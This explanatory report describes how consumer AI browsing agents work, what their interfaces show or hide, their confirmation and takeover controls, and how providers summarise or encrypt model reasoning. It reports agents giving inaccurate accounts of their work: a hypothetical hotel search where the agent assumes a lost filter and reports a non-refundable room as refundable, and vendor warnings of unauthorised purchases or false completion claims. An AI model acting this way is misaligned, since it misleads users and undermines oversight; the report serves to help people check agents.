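# AI agents that browse the web for consumers: what they show, what they hide, and what users can check

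## How a browsing agent carries out a request

A browsing agent is a language model connected to a web browser. It opens pages, reads them, clicks and types to carry out a user's request, such as comparing flights, filling in a form or reserving a table. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both have a setting that lets the assistant operate websites as well as answer questions. OpenAI originally called its setting agent mode.

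A run is everything the agent does between receiving the request and delivering its final report, and it can take minutes or hours. During the run, the user sees a plan, short descriptions of the steps, and perhaps a live page or some screenshots. The user has to judge the result without seeing most of the page content the model received, many of its requests to other software, or the text it generated before its answer.

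### How the model operates a browser

A language model takes in text and images and generates text. It cannot operate a browser itself, so a second program, the harness, does this for it. The model generates a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something, such as run a search, click a button or query a connected app. The harness carries out the request and sends the result back to the model.

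In OpenAI's guide for developers, the harness sends the model a task, executes the actions the model returns, and sends back a screenshot. One sample call in the guide is to left-click a search field at a point 405 pixels across and 157 pixels down the screen, and then type "penguin". The harness carries out both actions as mouse and keyboard input and returns a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model returns no more calls and leaves a message for the user. The sample call is already marked "completed" when it reaches the harness, because that status means only that the model has finished generating the call. Only the next screenshot can show whether the click had any effect.

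A single call can include several actions, so one line in a list of steps may stand for several events on the page. OpenAI recommends that developers let its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs, which can combine several actions, loops and conditions in one call. In the browser-use framework, which many researchers build on, the model can take up to four actions per turn, so a budget of 20 steps allows up to 80 actions (*ComponentBench*, 2026).

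*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google checks an agent's actions before Chrome carries them out. A planning model reads the page and proposes an action, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or vetoes it. The critic receives data about the proposed action but none of the page's unfiltered content, so a malicious page cannot influence it directly. After a veto, the planning model must make a new plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

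### What happens in one step

A step is one cycle of this exchange. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind the company's first browsing agent, divides the cycle into perception, reasoning and action.

The harness gives the model an observation of the page. This can be a screenshot, the page's text, or the accessibility tree, a structured list of page elements that browsers also provide to screen readers. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) shows part of such a tree for a shop's administration page, where entry 14 is a button labeled "Reload Data". The model can refer to element 14 in its call instead of giving coordinates. Other harnesses draw element numbers onto the screenshot.

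Whether an agent receives page text or only screenshots makes a large difference to how many tasks it completes. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with page text and with screenshots alone. On unmodified websites, the screenshot-only agents' pass rates were 21 to 51 percentage points lower, though the two groups also used different harnesses, which may account for part of the gap.

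An observation can also differ from the page a person would see. Parker explains that in Chrome's design, the model does not receive embedded frames from sites unrelated to the task, so it does not receive a banner advertisement that the user sees. A program that fetches pages without a full browser may receive little of their content. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched 10,307 addresses and found that 20.9% of the pages that a simple program received with a success code lacked their main content. These included error pages, tests to keep out bots, and empty shells.

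After the observation, the model generates raw reasoning, or chain of thought, which is text for its own use before it acts or answers. Providers withhold most of this text and show users a shortened version at best. The model then issues its tool call, and the result becomes the next step's observation. Before making a payment or taking another action that is hard to undo, the agent is supposed to pause and show the user a confirmation request, which the user can approve or refuse.

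Harnesses differ in how much information from earlier steps they give the model. OpenAI's 2025 model considered past screenshots along with the current one. *Probe to Act* (2026) reports that most research agents keep only their recent actions and the reasons they gave for them, and discard all earlier screenshots and page structures because reprocessing them takes too much computation. If such an agent records something incorrectly, it may no longer have the screenshot or page structure that would reveal the mistake.

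### The full record and the visible trace

One can write a run of *n* steps as a sequence:

*R* = (*q*, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, *f*), with *s*ₜ = (*o*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *u*ₜ)

The sequence starts with the user's request *q* and ends with the final report *f*. Each step *s*ₜ holds an observation *o*ₜ, raw reasoning *r*ₜ, an action *a*ₜ, and the address *u*ₜ of the page that the model observed. *Probe to Act* treats the reasoning and the action as a joint draw from a probability distribution π, which in slightly changed notation looks like this:

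(*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ~ π( · | *p*, *q*, *H*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

Here *p* is the system prompt, the instructions that the developer gives the model, and *H*ₜ₋₁ is whatever the harness has kept from earlier steps. Because each step is sampled at random, the same request can lead to different runs.

The full record consists of *p* and *R*, which together contain all inputs, raw reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It includes observations that the harness has dropped from *H*, so it contains more than the model is given at any one step. Researchers who build their own test websites can log even more. For every action, the system in *Back to Basics* (2026) saves the address, the page's code, the accessibility tree, the scroll position and a screenshot, along with every network request and its response. The web server keeps a separate log of the same requests, but a company whose agent visits other people's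 websites can't access that log.

The visible trace is the part of the run that the interface shows. It can be written as *V* = *g*(*p*, *R*), where *g* stands for everything the interface does to the record. *g* leaves out most observations, shortens or removes the reasoning, and often replaces a tool call with a phrase such as "Sorting by price". *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which tested six agents on 300 tasks, notes that OpenAI's Operator, an early product, provided no intermediate thoughts at all. Because *g* discards information, two different runs can produce the same trace, and a user who has only the trace cannot tell them apart.

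Much of the information that gets lost is page state, the condition of a page when the agent read it, including filters, sort order, location, login and date. Some sites include the filters and sort order in the web address, where a later reader can find them. The address usually doesn't show login or location, so a link in the final report may open a page with different prices from those the agent saw.

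### Browsers in the cloud and on the user's device

Page state depends partly on whose browser the agent uses. A cloud browser runs on a computer that the provider controls. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that has its own cookies and sign-ins and does not use the open tabs, saved passwords, extensions or browsing history from the user's browser. It keeps working after the user closes their computer or turns off their phone. Some websites block it but open normally for the user.

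A local browser runs on the user's device. In Chrome's auto browse feature, the clicks and keystrokes happen in that browser while the model runs in the cloud, as 9to5Google (2026) reported at launch. The agent can reach every site where the user is already signed in. The sites it visits appear in the user's Chrome history with a special icon, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

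The price an agent finds for a hotel can depend on whether it uses a local or a cloud browser. If a booking site gives members a discount, it will show the discounted price in a local browser where the user has signed in, and the full price in a cloud browser without that login.

A single run can use both arrangements. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can browse through the user's own Chrome, needs the device to stay awake. Google says that if the device goes off before the task is done, Spark may finish it in a remote browser, which is a new instance and not a copy of the local one. OpenAI's desktop app has a built-in browser in which the user and ChatGPT can see the same page. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that this browser also has its own state. A browser window on the user's screen therefore may not have the logins from the user's everyday browser.

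### An example: the refundable hotel room

Suppose a user asks an agent to "find the cheapest refundable hotel room near the station for two nights" and gives the dates 12 to 14 March. The agent uses a cloud browser to search a fictional booking site, and its model receives screenshots and page addresses. All prices are totals for both nights.

| Step | Full record: page and address | Full record: raw reasoning and action | What the user sees |
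|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page of the booking site | "Search near the station for 12–14 March." Submits the search. | Searching for hotels near the station |
| 2 | 64 hotels in the site's recommended order | "The room must be refundable." Ticks the box "Free cancellation". | Filtering for free cancellation |
| 3 | 23 hotels, box ticked, first entry €231; address contains "refundable=1" | "Filter is on. Now find the cheapest." Sorts by price. | Sorting by price, lowest first |
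| 4 | 64 hotels, box empty; Hotel Linden €148, Station Inn €162, Hotel Merian €184 with the label "free cancellation"; "refundable=1" missing from the address | "Filtered and sorted. Hotel Linden is cheapest." Opens Hotel Linden. | Checking Hotel Linden |
| 5 | Hotel Linden: double room €148, 350 metres from the station; no cancellation terms in view | "Refundable, since the filter is on. Compare one more." Opens Station Inn. | Comparing with Station Inn |
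| 6 | Station Inn: double room €162, 500 metres from the station; no cancellation terms in view | "Linden is €14 cheaper." Writes the final report. | "The cheapest refundable room near the station is at Hotel Linden: €148 for two nights." |

The site dropped the filter for refundable rooms when it reloaded the list in the new order. Neither Hotel Linden's €148 room nor the room at Station Inn is refundable. The right answer was Hotel Merian at €184. A user who books Hotel Linden based on the agent's report and then cancels loses €148.

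Every line in the right-hand column before the final report is true. The agent did filter, sort and check Hotel Linden. Those lines describe the agent's actions, but the error appears on the page it saw at step 4, where the box is empty and the number of hotels has jumped from 23 back to 64. Anyone with the full record could find the error in a minute. Someone watching the live page at that moment might also have caught it, but only some products show one. If the harness discards old screenshots, the model has only its notes by step 5, and they record that it applied a filter but not that the filter has gone.

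The hotels are made up, but agents do fail in this way. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) audited recorded runs and found agents that typed a search, ignored date pickers, price sliders or sort menus, and returned the first plausible candidate even though it broke one of the user's conditions. In OpenAI's early trials, a search for a London concert hall succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed to the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 without those hints. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the model dates from January 2025.

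In a newer study, Yin and colleagues altered websites in ways that a competent user could notice and work around. Some sites served out-of-date data, and others confirmed a change that the server had never made. The pass rates of six agents fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points, compared with 10.0 points for human participants on their first attempt. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which have since had successors. Because the researchers planted all of the faults, these figures measure how well agents cope with faulty pages but not how often real sites have such faults.

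### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

In October 2024, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, demonstrated a model operating a computer. On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Operator used its own browser in the cloud. Willison wrote the same day that its interface looked very similar to Anthropic's demonstration (Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025).

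On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator with deep research, its tool for long written investigations, to make ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes the agent's virtual computer, which had a visual browser, a text browser and a command line. On 21 October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas for macOS, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, and the agent then ran on the user's own machine. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), agent mode worked in the same browser the user did.

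In *The new era of browsing*, Google announced auto browse for Chrome, at first for paying subscribers in the United States, and gave researching hotel and flight prices as an example use. The feature launched on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, along with the desktop app's built-in browser and an updated extension that brings ChatGPT into Chrome's sidebar. ChatGPT can now also fill in forms on sites where the user has already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. The older ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* refers its users to ChatGPT Work.

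OpenAI also shut down Atlas. It gave 9 August 2026 as the shutdown date in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* and has since confirmed the shutdown in *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work handled only public websites at first. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that since 25 August 2026 users have been able to sign in to their own accounts through it, and that the session stays open on OpenAI's computer afterwards.

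## What the products show during and after a run

What the product shows and saves determines whether a user can catch an error like the lost hotel filter, during the run or afterwards. The companies also change their rules from month to month. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* ruled out permanent deletions, such as emptying an email trash folder, regardless of the user's permissions. By November, Anthropic allowed them with the user's explicit permission.

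### Displays and controls

Some parts of these interfaces, such as a glowing tab, a line of step text or a list of sources, only inform the user. Others let the user control the run. Plan approval and confirmation requests pause the run until the user answers. Stop and takeover buttons work at any time, but they help only if the user is watching and notices the problem soon enough.

How useful a pause is depends on the information the user sees with it. When an agent asks whether it may open a booking site, the user sees an address and can refuse a suspicious one, but this check doesn't help ensure that the agent later picks the right room.

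### ChatGPT Work

In ChatGPT Work, the user describes the result they want, and ChatGPT decides whether to use the cloud browser, a connected app or both. OpenAI does not mention a step where the user approves a plan before the run starts. Progress appears in the conversation, and OpenAI advises users to check website addresses, sign-in previews, screenshots and confirmation requests as they appear.

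The run can stop for the user at three points, one of which is when ChatGPT reaches a website for the first time. Under the default setting, "Always ask", it asks for permission to use the site. Under "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe. "Always allow" turns off these requests, and OpenAI recommends against it. Users can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting.

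ChatGPT stops again at a sign-in page. A separate model first checks the request for signs of phishing. The user then sees the address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live website before typing a password. The password goes directly to the remote browser, not to ChatGPT's model. The browser stays signed in until the login expires or the user clears it, so later runs on the same site usually skip this pause.

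ChatGPT should also ask before any action that would be hard to reverse or would create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. OpenAI's examples are confirming a booking and making a payment. The request appears in the chat and is still required if the user has already given ChatGPT permission to use the website.

ChatGPT does not pause for actions outside these rules. Once the user has allowed a site, it can search the site, set filters, sort lists, open pages and choose which offer to recommend. In the hotel example, ChatGPT would ask the user one question about the booking site and then nothing more until it gave the wrong answer. If the user had also asked for a booking, ChatGPT should have asked for confirmation first, but OpenAI does not specify whether the confirmation request must include the cancellation terms.

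Some actions are hard to classify under the rule. For example, OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software. A changed record may be easy or difficult to restore, depending on the software, and ChatGPT has to judge which.

If ChatGPT gets stuck, it asks the user to take over the cloud browser. The user can also request a link that gives them control. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a trial of this the day after OpenAI introduced sign-in for the feature in August 2026. The reviewer could not get takeover to work in Safari on a Mac. Sometimes ChatGPT requested a takeover but the interface was frozen, or the login panel never appeared. On an iPhone, the reviewer took over and passed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, after several attempts. This was one person's trial of a new feature,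 but it shows that a takeover control can fail when the user needs it.

The desktop app's built-in browser makes watching easier because the user and ChatGPT share the page. The user can mark an element on the page and leave a comment for ChatGPT to act on. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks before it uses a new website, unless the user has chosen a looser setting, and may ask before saving a download.

A shared page may not show everything an agent does, because some websites offer site tools, which are functions the agent can call directly without clicking through the page. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, these may include functions that the page does not offer, so the app displays them separately. On a site with such tools, the address bar has an arrow that turns from gray to blue while a tool is in use. Selecting the arrow opens a list of the tools, which indicates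 whether each can only read information or also make changes. A "recently used" button shows the latest ones. The conversation lists site-tool activity in order, and the Sources view groups it by website.

OpenAI's confirmation rules are more specific here than for the cloud browser. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it shares personal information, makes a purchase, deletes data, changes account permissions or sends a message. Before it shares sensitive information, it explains what it will send, where and why. It asks immediately before sending, even if the user has already approved the website or the whole task.

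ChatGPT can also work in the user's own Chrome through an extension. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the extension has offered two modes since 15 October 2026: Chat mode, in which ChatGPT only reads the open tabs, and Work mode, in which it can operate them. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks it to fill in a registration form "and stop before submitting". Users can request an extra pause this way, but the run stops there only if the model follows the instruction.

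OpenAI's Chrome extension keeps the tabs for each task in their own group. By default, it asks about each new website, and the user can allow the site for the current chat, allow it permanently or decline. Another setting turns these questions off, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, which uses the extension's name from June 2026. The user cannot grant permanent access to the browser history. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, the extension keeps useful pages for review when the task is finished.

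The display used to look different. Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?* describes a test of OpenAI's Atlas browser, which has since shut down. The reporter asked it to book a table at a Mexican restaurant in Tucson and watched the mouse cursor move through a reservation site for about 90 seconds. While comparing laptops, the agent displayed a written account of its reasoning. After summarizing five emails, it showed clickable screenshots.

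### Plan review in Gemini

Of the current products here, Gemini's auto browse in Chrome puts the most weight on the plan. Google sets out the following sequence:

1. The user describes the task and submits it.
2. Gemini presents a plan. Google asks the user to check that Gemini has correctly understood the request, the open page and the user's personal information.
3. The user clicks "Start Task", and Gemini begins work in a tab with an auto browse icon.
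4. If Gemini needs the user, a notification appears at the top of the browser. The user may have to confirm a step, carry it out personally or let Gemini sign in with a saved password.
5. The user can click "Take over task" at any time and later give the task back. Clicking "Stop" or closing the tab ends it.

Reading the plan can help users catch a misunderstanding, such as the wrong dates or city, but not an error that happens later in the run. In the hotel search, a plan to filter for free cancellation, sort by price and report the cheapest room would have been correct, and most users would have approved it, but the booking site dropped the filter two steps later.

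Google says that once a task has started, Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before it sends communications, changes the user's data, submits web forms, schedules events or opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Gemini may ask the user to take over to complete a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. At launch, the user had to press the final button for a purchase or a social media post, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro*. The article also describes a glow around the active tab and a side panel with step-by-step text.

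Neither list covers scrolling, filtering, sorting, comparing offers or adding items to a cart. Google also warns that Gemini chooses which sites to visit and may share the user's personal information with them. The user approves the plan by selecting "Start Task", but Google does not promise that Gemini will ask again each time it opens another ordinary site.

Google warns that, despite these safeguards, Gemini may buy something without permission, put the wrong quantity in a cart or wrongly report that it has finished a task. It calls monitoring the most important protection and tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

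### Claude, Copilot and Comet

Claude in Chrome has two side panels, and only the older one shows a plan. In this "classic" panel, if the user has chosen manual approval, Claude lists the websites it wants to visit and the approach it will take. The user can approve the plan or ask for changes. After approval, Claude works on its own but must ask before it uses another website or departs from the approach. This requirement is a firmer commitment than Google makes for its own plan.

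The newer panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*, Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers now get this panel but can switch back to the classic one. The newer panel doesn't show users a plan to approve. In its manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action, allow everything on the website or refuse.

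The newer panel starts in "Automatically approve" rather than manual mode. In this default mode, Claude reviews each action for safety and blocks those it judges unsafe. After a block, it looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. If it keeps running into blocks, it goes back to asking about every step. Anthropic says the review looks for things such as attempts to leak data and prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in a page to misdirect the agent. A lost hotel filter is neither, so there is no reason to expect the review to pause the run for it.

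A third mode, "Skip all approvals", removes the questions and the automatic review. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude doesn't pause to ask in this mode, but some actions need explicit permission in every mode, including granting authorizations, entering potentially sensitive information and making permanent deletions. A user cannot tell from the guide which statement applies to those actions.

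While Claude works, its tabs are in their own colored group. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that the newer panel saves every session to the user's history, where they can open it on another device. The extension settings also include a permission history, which helps users check what they agreed to.

Microsoft's Browse with Copilot works in the user's Edge window and marks its tab with a cursor icon. Microsoft says the user can see each step in real time and take control at any point. Copilot asks for the user's "attention and supervision" when it buys something, books a reservation, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. It is unclear from this wording whether Copilot waits for an answer or only asks the user to watch. On banking and email sites, it may ask the user to monitor the work or take over. It may also ask the user to approve a site that does not seem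 directly related to the task, which suggests that it often uses relevant sites without asking.

Copilot has the best-documented display after a run. It saves screenshots of the pages it visited as part of the conversation, so the user can review its work, and keeps them for up to 30 days unless the user deletes the conversation sooner. Copilot takes no screenshots while the user is in control. This keeps payment details out of the record, but it also means the record doesn't show what happened during that time.

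Perplexity's Comet is a full browser with a built-in agent. According to its entry in the AI Agent Index, a research database, Comet tints the browser while the agent works and lists the agent's actions in a sidebar. Users can pause or stop the agent, but the researchers found hardly any opportunity to take over or give feedback during a run, and they never saw Comet ask for approval.

In November 2025, Perplexity changed Comet so that it asks for permission before acting directly in the browser, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs*. LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* reports that the assistant also asks before sensitive actions. Organizations can let their members turn on "Always Allow", which skips the confirmation, according to a copy of Perplexity's *Managing Comet Assistant Permissions*. Since September 2026, browser control has also required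 credits for Perplexity Computer. Cubbins (2026) describes paying subscribers' annoyance in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*.

The products differ most clearly when a task ends in a purchase. ChatGPT asks for confirmation and can then pay. Gemini may hand the last step to the user. Copilot asks the user to supervise, and Claude in Chrome will not buy anything in any mode.

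Pausing for approval takes time, which may help explain why Anthropic made automatic approval the default. In the Consumer Reports test, an earlier version of Copilot in Edge asked for permission just to browse Samsung's website. It took six and a half minutes to complete the laptop comparison, compared with about two for Atlas.

### The products compared

In the table, "not documented" means the company's help pages do not describe the feature, although the product may have it. The entries for Comet come from the AI Agent Index and press reports.

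| Product and date checked | Plan to approve | Live display | Screenshots for the user | Pauses for | Takeover | Source list | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser (28 Nov 2026) | Not documented | Progress in chat; page through a link | Yes; storage time not documented | New sites, sign-in, commitments | On request or when stuck | Sources with the result | Conversation, logins |
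| ChatGPT, built-in browser (21 July 2026; site tools 5 Sept 2026) | Not documented | Shared page; site-tool activity | Not documented | New sites, sensitive actions | Not documented | By website, for site tools | Conversation, browsing history |
| ChatGPT in Chrome (22 June 2026) | Not documented | Grouped tabs | Not documented | New sites, browser history, sensitive actions | When ChatGPT asks | Not documented | Conversation, useful pages |
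| Gemini auto browse (27 July 2026) | Yes | Marked tab; step text at launch | Not documented | Start, messages, forms, data changes, events, sensitive sites | Any time | Not documented | Chat, Chrome history |
| Claude in Chrome (5 Sept to 5 Dec 2026) | Classic panel only | Colored tab group | Not documented | Depends on mode | Not documented | Not documented | Conversation, permission history |
| Comet (Nov 2025; index entry undated) | Not documented | Tinted browser, list of actions | Not documented | Browser control, sensitive actions | Pause or stop only | Not documented | Not documented |
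| Copilot in Edge (21 Nov 2026) | Not documented | Each step, in the tab | Yes, up to 30 days | Supervision of purchases, bookings, emails, deletions; unrelated sites | Any time | Not documented | Conversation, record of work, screenshots |

### Runs that continue without the user

The live displays are useful only if someone is watching. A run in ChatGPT's cloud browser doesn't depend on the user's device, and it pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. A research task may need none of these if the user has already allowed the website and the login is still valid. The agent can then complete the final report without anyone having seen any of the pages it visited.

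A user who returns later can see the conversation, the report and its sources. A takeover link opens the browser in its current state, so it doesn't show pages the agent has already left. Screenshots could show those pages, but OpenAI does not specify which steps they cover or how long they remain available. Users can clear cookies site by site in the settings, but OpenAI's help page doesn't mention a list of the pages the cloud browser visited.

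Agents running in the background can still ask for confirmation, but a user who hasn't watched the run has less information for judging the request. Suppose the agent had gone on to book Hotel Linden and asked for approval while the user was on a train. The request would show the hotel, the price and perhaps the dates, all correct. With only that text to go by, the user couldn't tell that the filter box had been empty, which someone who had watched the search might remember.

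Local runs can go unwatched too. Claude in Chrome keeps working when the user switches to another tab, as long as Chrome stays open, and can notify the user when it finishes or needs permission. It can also run tasks on a daily or weekly schedule. Gemini can carry out several auto browse tasks at once while the user reads something else. In these cases, the live page is still open in a tab the user isn't looking at. *Perplexity Comet AI Browser*, from the consultancy Gend, describes a paid Background Assistant that shows progress in a dashboard.

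How much a user can reconstruct after a run depends on what the product saved. If Gemini had run the hotel search in the user's Chrome, the browser history would probably contain the address with "refundable=1" and the later one without it. A careful user could spot the difference if they knew what to look for. A saved screenshot from Copilot would be easier to read because it would show the empty box and the 64 hotels. The user would have up to 30 days to look at it.

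## How hidden reasoning becomes a short summary

A saved screenshot can show that the filter box was unticked, but not why the agent carried on as if it were ticked. The model's raw reasoning comes closest to explaining why, but users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini see at most a summary of it.

The model generates its reasoning on the provider's servers, the same way it generates an answer. The provider keeps the full text there, and other software, often a second language model, condenses it. The app receives the shorter version and may show it as a single line, put it in a panel that opens with a click, or leave it out.

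A summary often has a heading and a short paragraph. In one sample from OpenAI's developer guide, the user asks for the capital of France. The summary's heading is "Answering a simple question". The paragraph below it is about keeping the answer brief, and it is much longer than the answer. An app can show the heading as its line of step text and keep the paragraph for the panel.

*Dissecting ChatGPT's Agent Mode*, an anonymous blog post, describes an exported record from the old ChatGPT agent. The file stored each thought as a heading and a longer text. For example, the heading "Verifying campground location" came with an explanation that a search had placed the campground in Vermont and that an official source should confirm it. The blogger says users never saw these thoughts. This evidence comes from a single run, and the longer text may itself have been a summary.

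### Who writes the summary

The companies document their summaries mainly for developers who build on their models. The companies' own consumer apps may show more or less than developers receive.

OpenAI never returns raw reasoning from the models it hosts, and it returns a summary only if the developer asks for one. The level of detail depends on the model. OpenAI's computer-use model supports a "concise" summarizer, while the older o4-mini supports a "detailed" one. In ChatGPT, a separate summarizer model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025).

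The summarizer may also change the text in other ways. When OpenAI began showing longer summaries for its o3-mini model in February 2025, it said that an extra step removes unsafe content, simplifies complex ideas and can translate the text into the user's language (TechRadar, *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*). Simplifying is probably the biggest problem for someone checking an agent's work, because it can easily drop a doubt or an unmet condition.

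Sometimes the model returns no summary. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three different prompts. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases for the three prompts, although the model generated an average of about 1,700 to 3,500 tokens, or word fragments, of hidden reasoning per case. The researchers graded only the final answers because they considered the summaries too unreliable to score.

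Those were legal analyses without a browser, but using tools may make the problem worse. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone replied that the older o3 model was known to omit summaries, particularly when a request included tools, and that OpenAI had improved the process for its GPT-5 models.

Anthropic's *Thinking* says that a different model from the one doing the reasoning writes the summary, and that the reasoning model never receives it. The reasoning model therefore cannot correct errors in the summary. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas. Its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return a summary only if the developer turns it on. Anthropic may also replace parts of the reasoning with unreadable blocks for safety.

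Google's *Gemini thinking* does not specify which model writes the summaries. Developers have to turn summaries on, and even then one may be missing if the model did little reasoning or the thought is an image. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all charge developers for the full reasoning but give them only the summary.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning and sometimes misstated it.

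A line of step text may be a progress update that the model wrote for the user, rather than a summary of its reasoning. Several current Claude models can write these updates before a tool call, describing what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic shortens the updates too, usually to a sentence or two. It recommends them for apps that hide the reasoning but show a status line at each step. The models write fewer updates in long chains of tool calls, so users may get the least commentary on the longest runs. OpenAI's models can also write short messages for the user before a tool call.

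### The filter step

The table for the hotel example gives only a few words of raw reasoning per step. If the model had generated more at step 2, when it ticked the "Free cancellation" box, the reasoning might have included the fact that some rooms with this label refund only part of the price, and a plan to check the terms on the hotel's own page before recommending a room.

A summarizer could reduce this to "Narrowing the list to refundable rooms", and the app could shorten it again to "Filtering for free cancellation". Both lines are accurate, but they omit the agent's plan to check the terms, which it never carried out. A user who saw that plan would have had a reason to check the terms before booking Hotel Linden.

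At step 5, the note "Refundable, since the filter is on" shows that the model inferred the cancellation terms from the filter instead of reading them on the page. The line on the user's screen does not show this.

The raw reasoning would not have given the user the full answer, though, because it includes the false claim that the filter is on. A careful reader would learn what to check, but would need the page from step 4 to find the mistake. Raw reasoning may also omit something that influenced the model's choice.

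### Encrypted reasoning

Developers who build their own agents receive the full reasoning, but the provider encrypts it, so they cannot read it. They receive it because the model may need it again after a tool call.

When a model makes a tool call, it stops generating text until the harness returns a result, and then has to continue from where it left off. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the encrypted reasoning to a "save state", without which the model "forgets" the reasoning that led to the call. The provider often stores this reasoning on its own servers. But some customers don't want the provider to retain their data, and some harnesses manage the conversation themselves. In these cases, the client software (the program that contacts the model) has to send the earlier conversation back with each request.

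In the hotel run, the model would generate reasoning about refunds, then a call to tick the box. The provider would encrypt the reasoning and send it to the harness along with the unencrypted call. The harness would tick the box and return the encrypted reasoning with a new screenshot. The provider would then decrypt the reasoning, and the model would use it to choose the next action.

The client cannot read the text because only the provider has the key. The client cannot usefully alter the text either, because the provider checks the returned data and rejects any altered block, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in his 2026 Cryptography Engineering post, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*.

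Saving the data on one's own computer does not make the reasoning readable. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Anthropic's coding agent to inspect its reasoning. The logs contained a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. The length of an encrypted block gives a rough idea of how much the model reasoned, and OpenAI also tells developers the number of reasoning tokens. Users can't tell from either measure whether the model considered the cancellation terms.

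### Reasons for withholding it

OpenAI has hidden raw reasoning since it released its first reasoning model, o1. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it explained why and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

One reason was competitive advantage. A competitor that collects enough of a model's reasoning can train its own model to imitate that model, which is known as distillation. This still concerns OpenAI, which removes earlier encrypted reasoning as one of its "safeguards against distillation" if a developer switches to a different family of models or to another organization's account mid-conversation. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but Claude 4 models return summaries. Anthropic now says that summarizing prevents misuse, and several of its models may refuse to repeat their reasoning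 in the answer.

Competitors could train their own models on an agent's visible reasoning, but this process, called distillation, normally requires a large number of examples, while someone checking a hotel search needs only one. A provider could show users the reasoning from their own runs and limit how much each account can view. Some risk would remain because competitors might open many accounts to get around the limit. The current policy of hiding the reasoning avoids that risk but takes away one way for users to check the result.

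Raw reasoning can also contain harmful or confidential material. OpenAI warns that it may reveal a developer's private instructions to the model. This is a good reason to remove particular passages, as Anthropic already does with its unreadable blocks, but a weaker reason to hide all the reasoning behind an ordinary hotel search. But automatic filters make mistakes. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the summarizer scored 0.95 on a measure of whether its output avoided unsafe content. A filter for raw text with a similar error rate would let some harmful passages through.

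OpenAI also keeps raw reasoning hidden because "it's hard to understand", according to a representative quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*. It can also be long, since a single response can involve tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. These are reasons to show a summary first, but they don't explain why users can't see the original if they want it.

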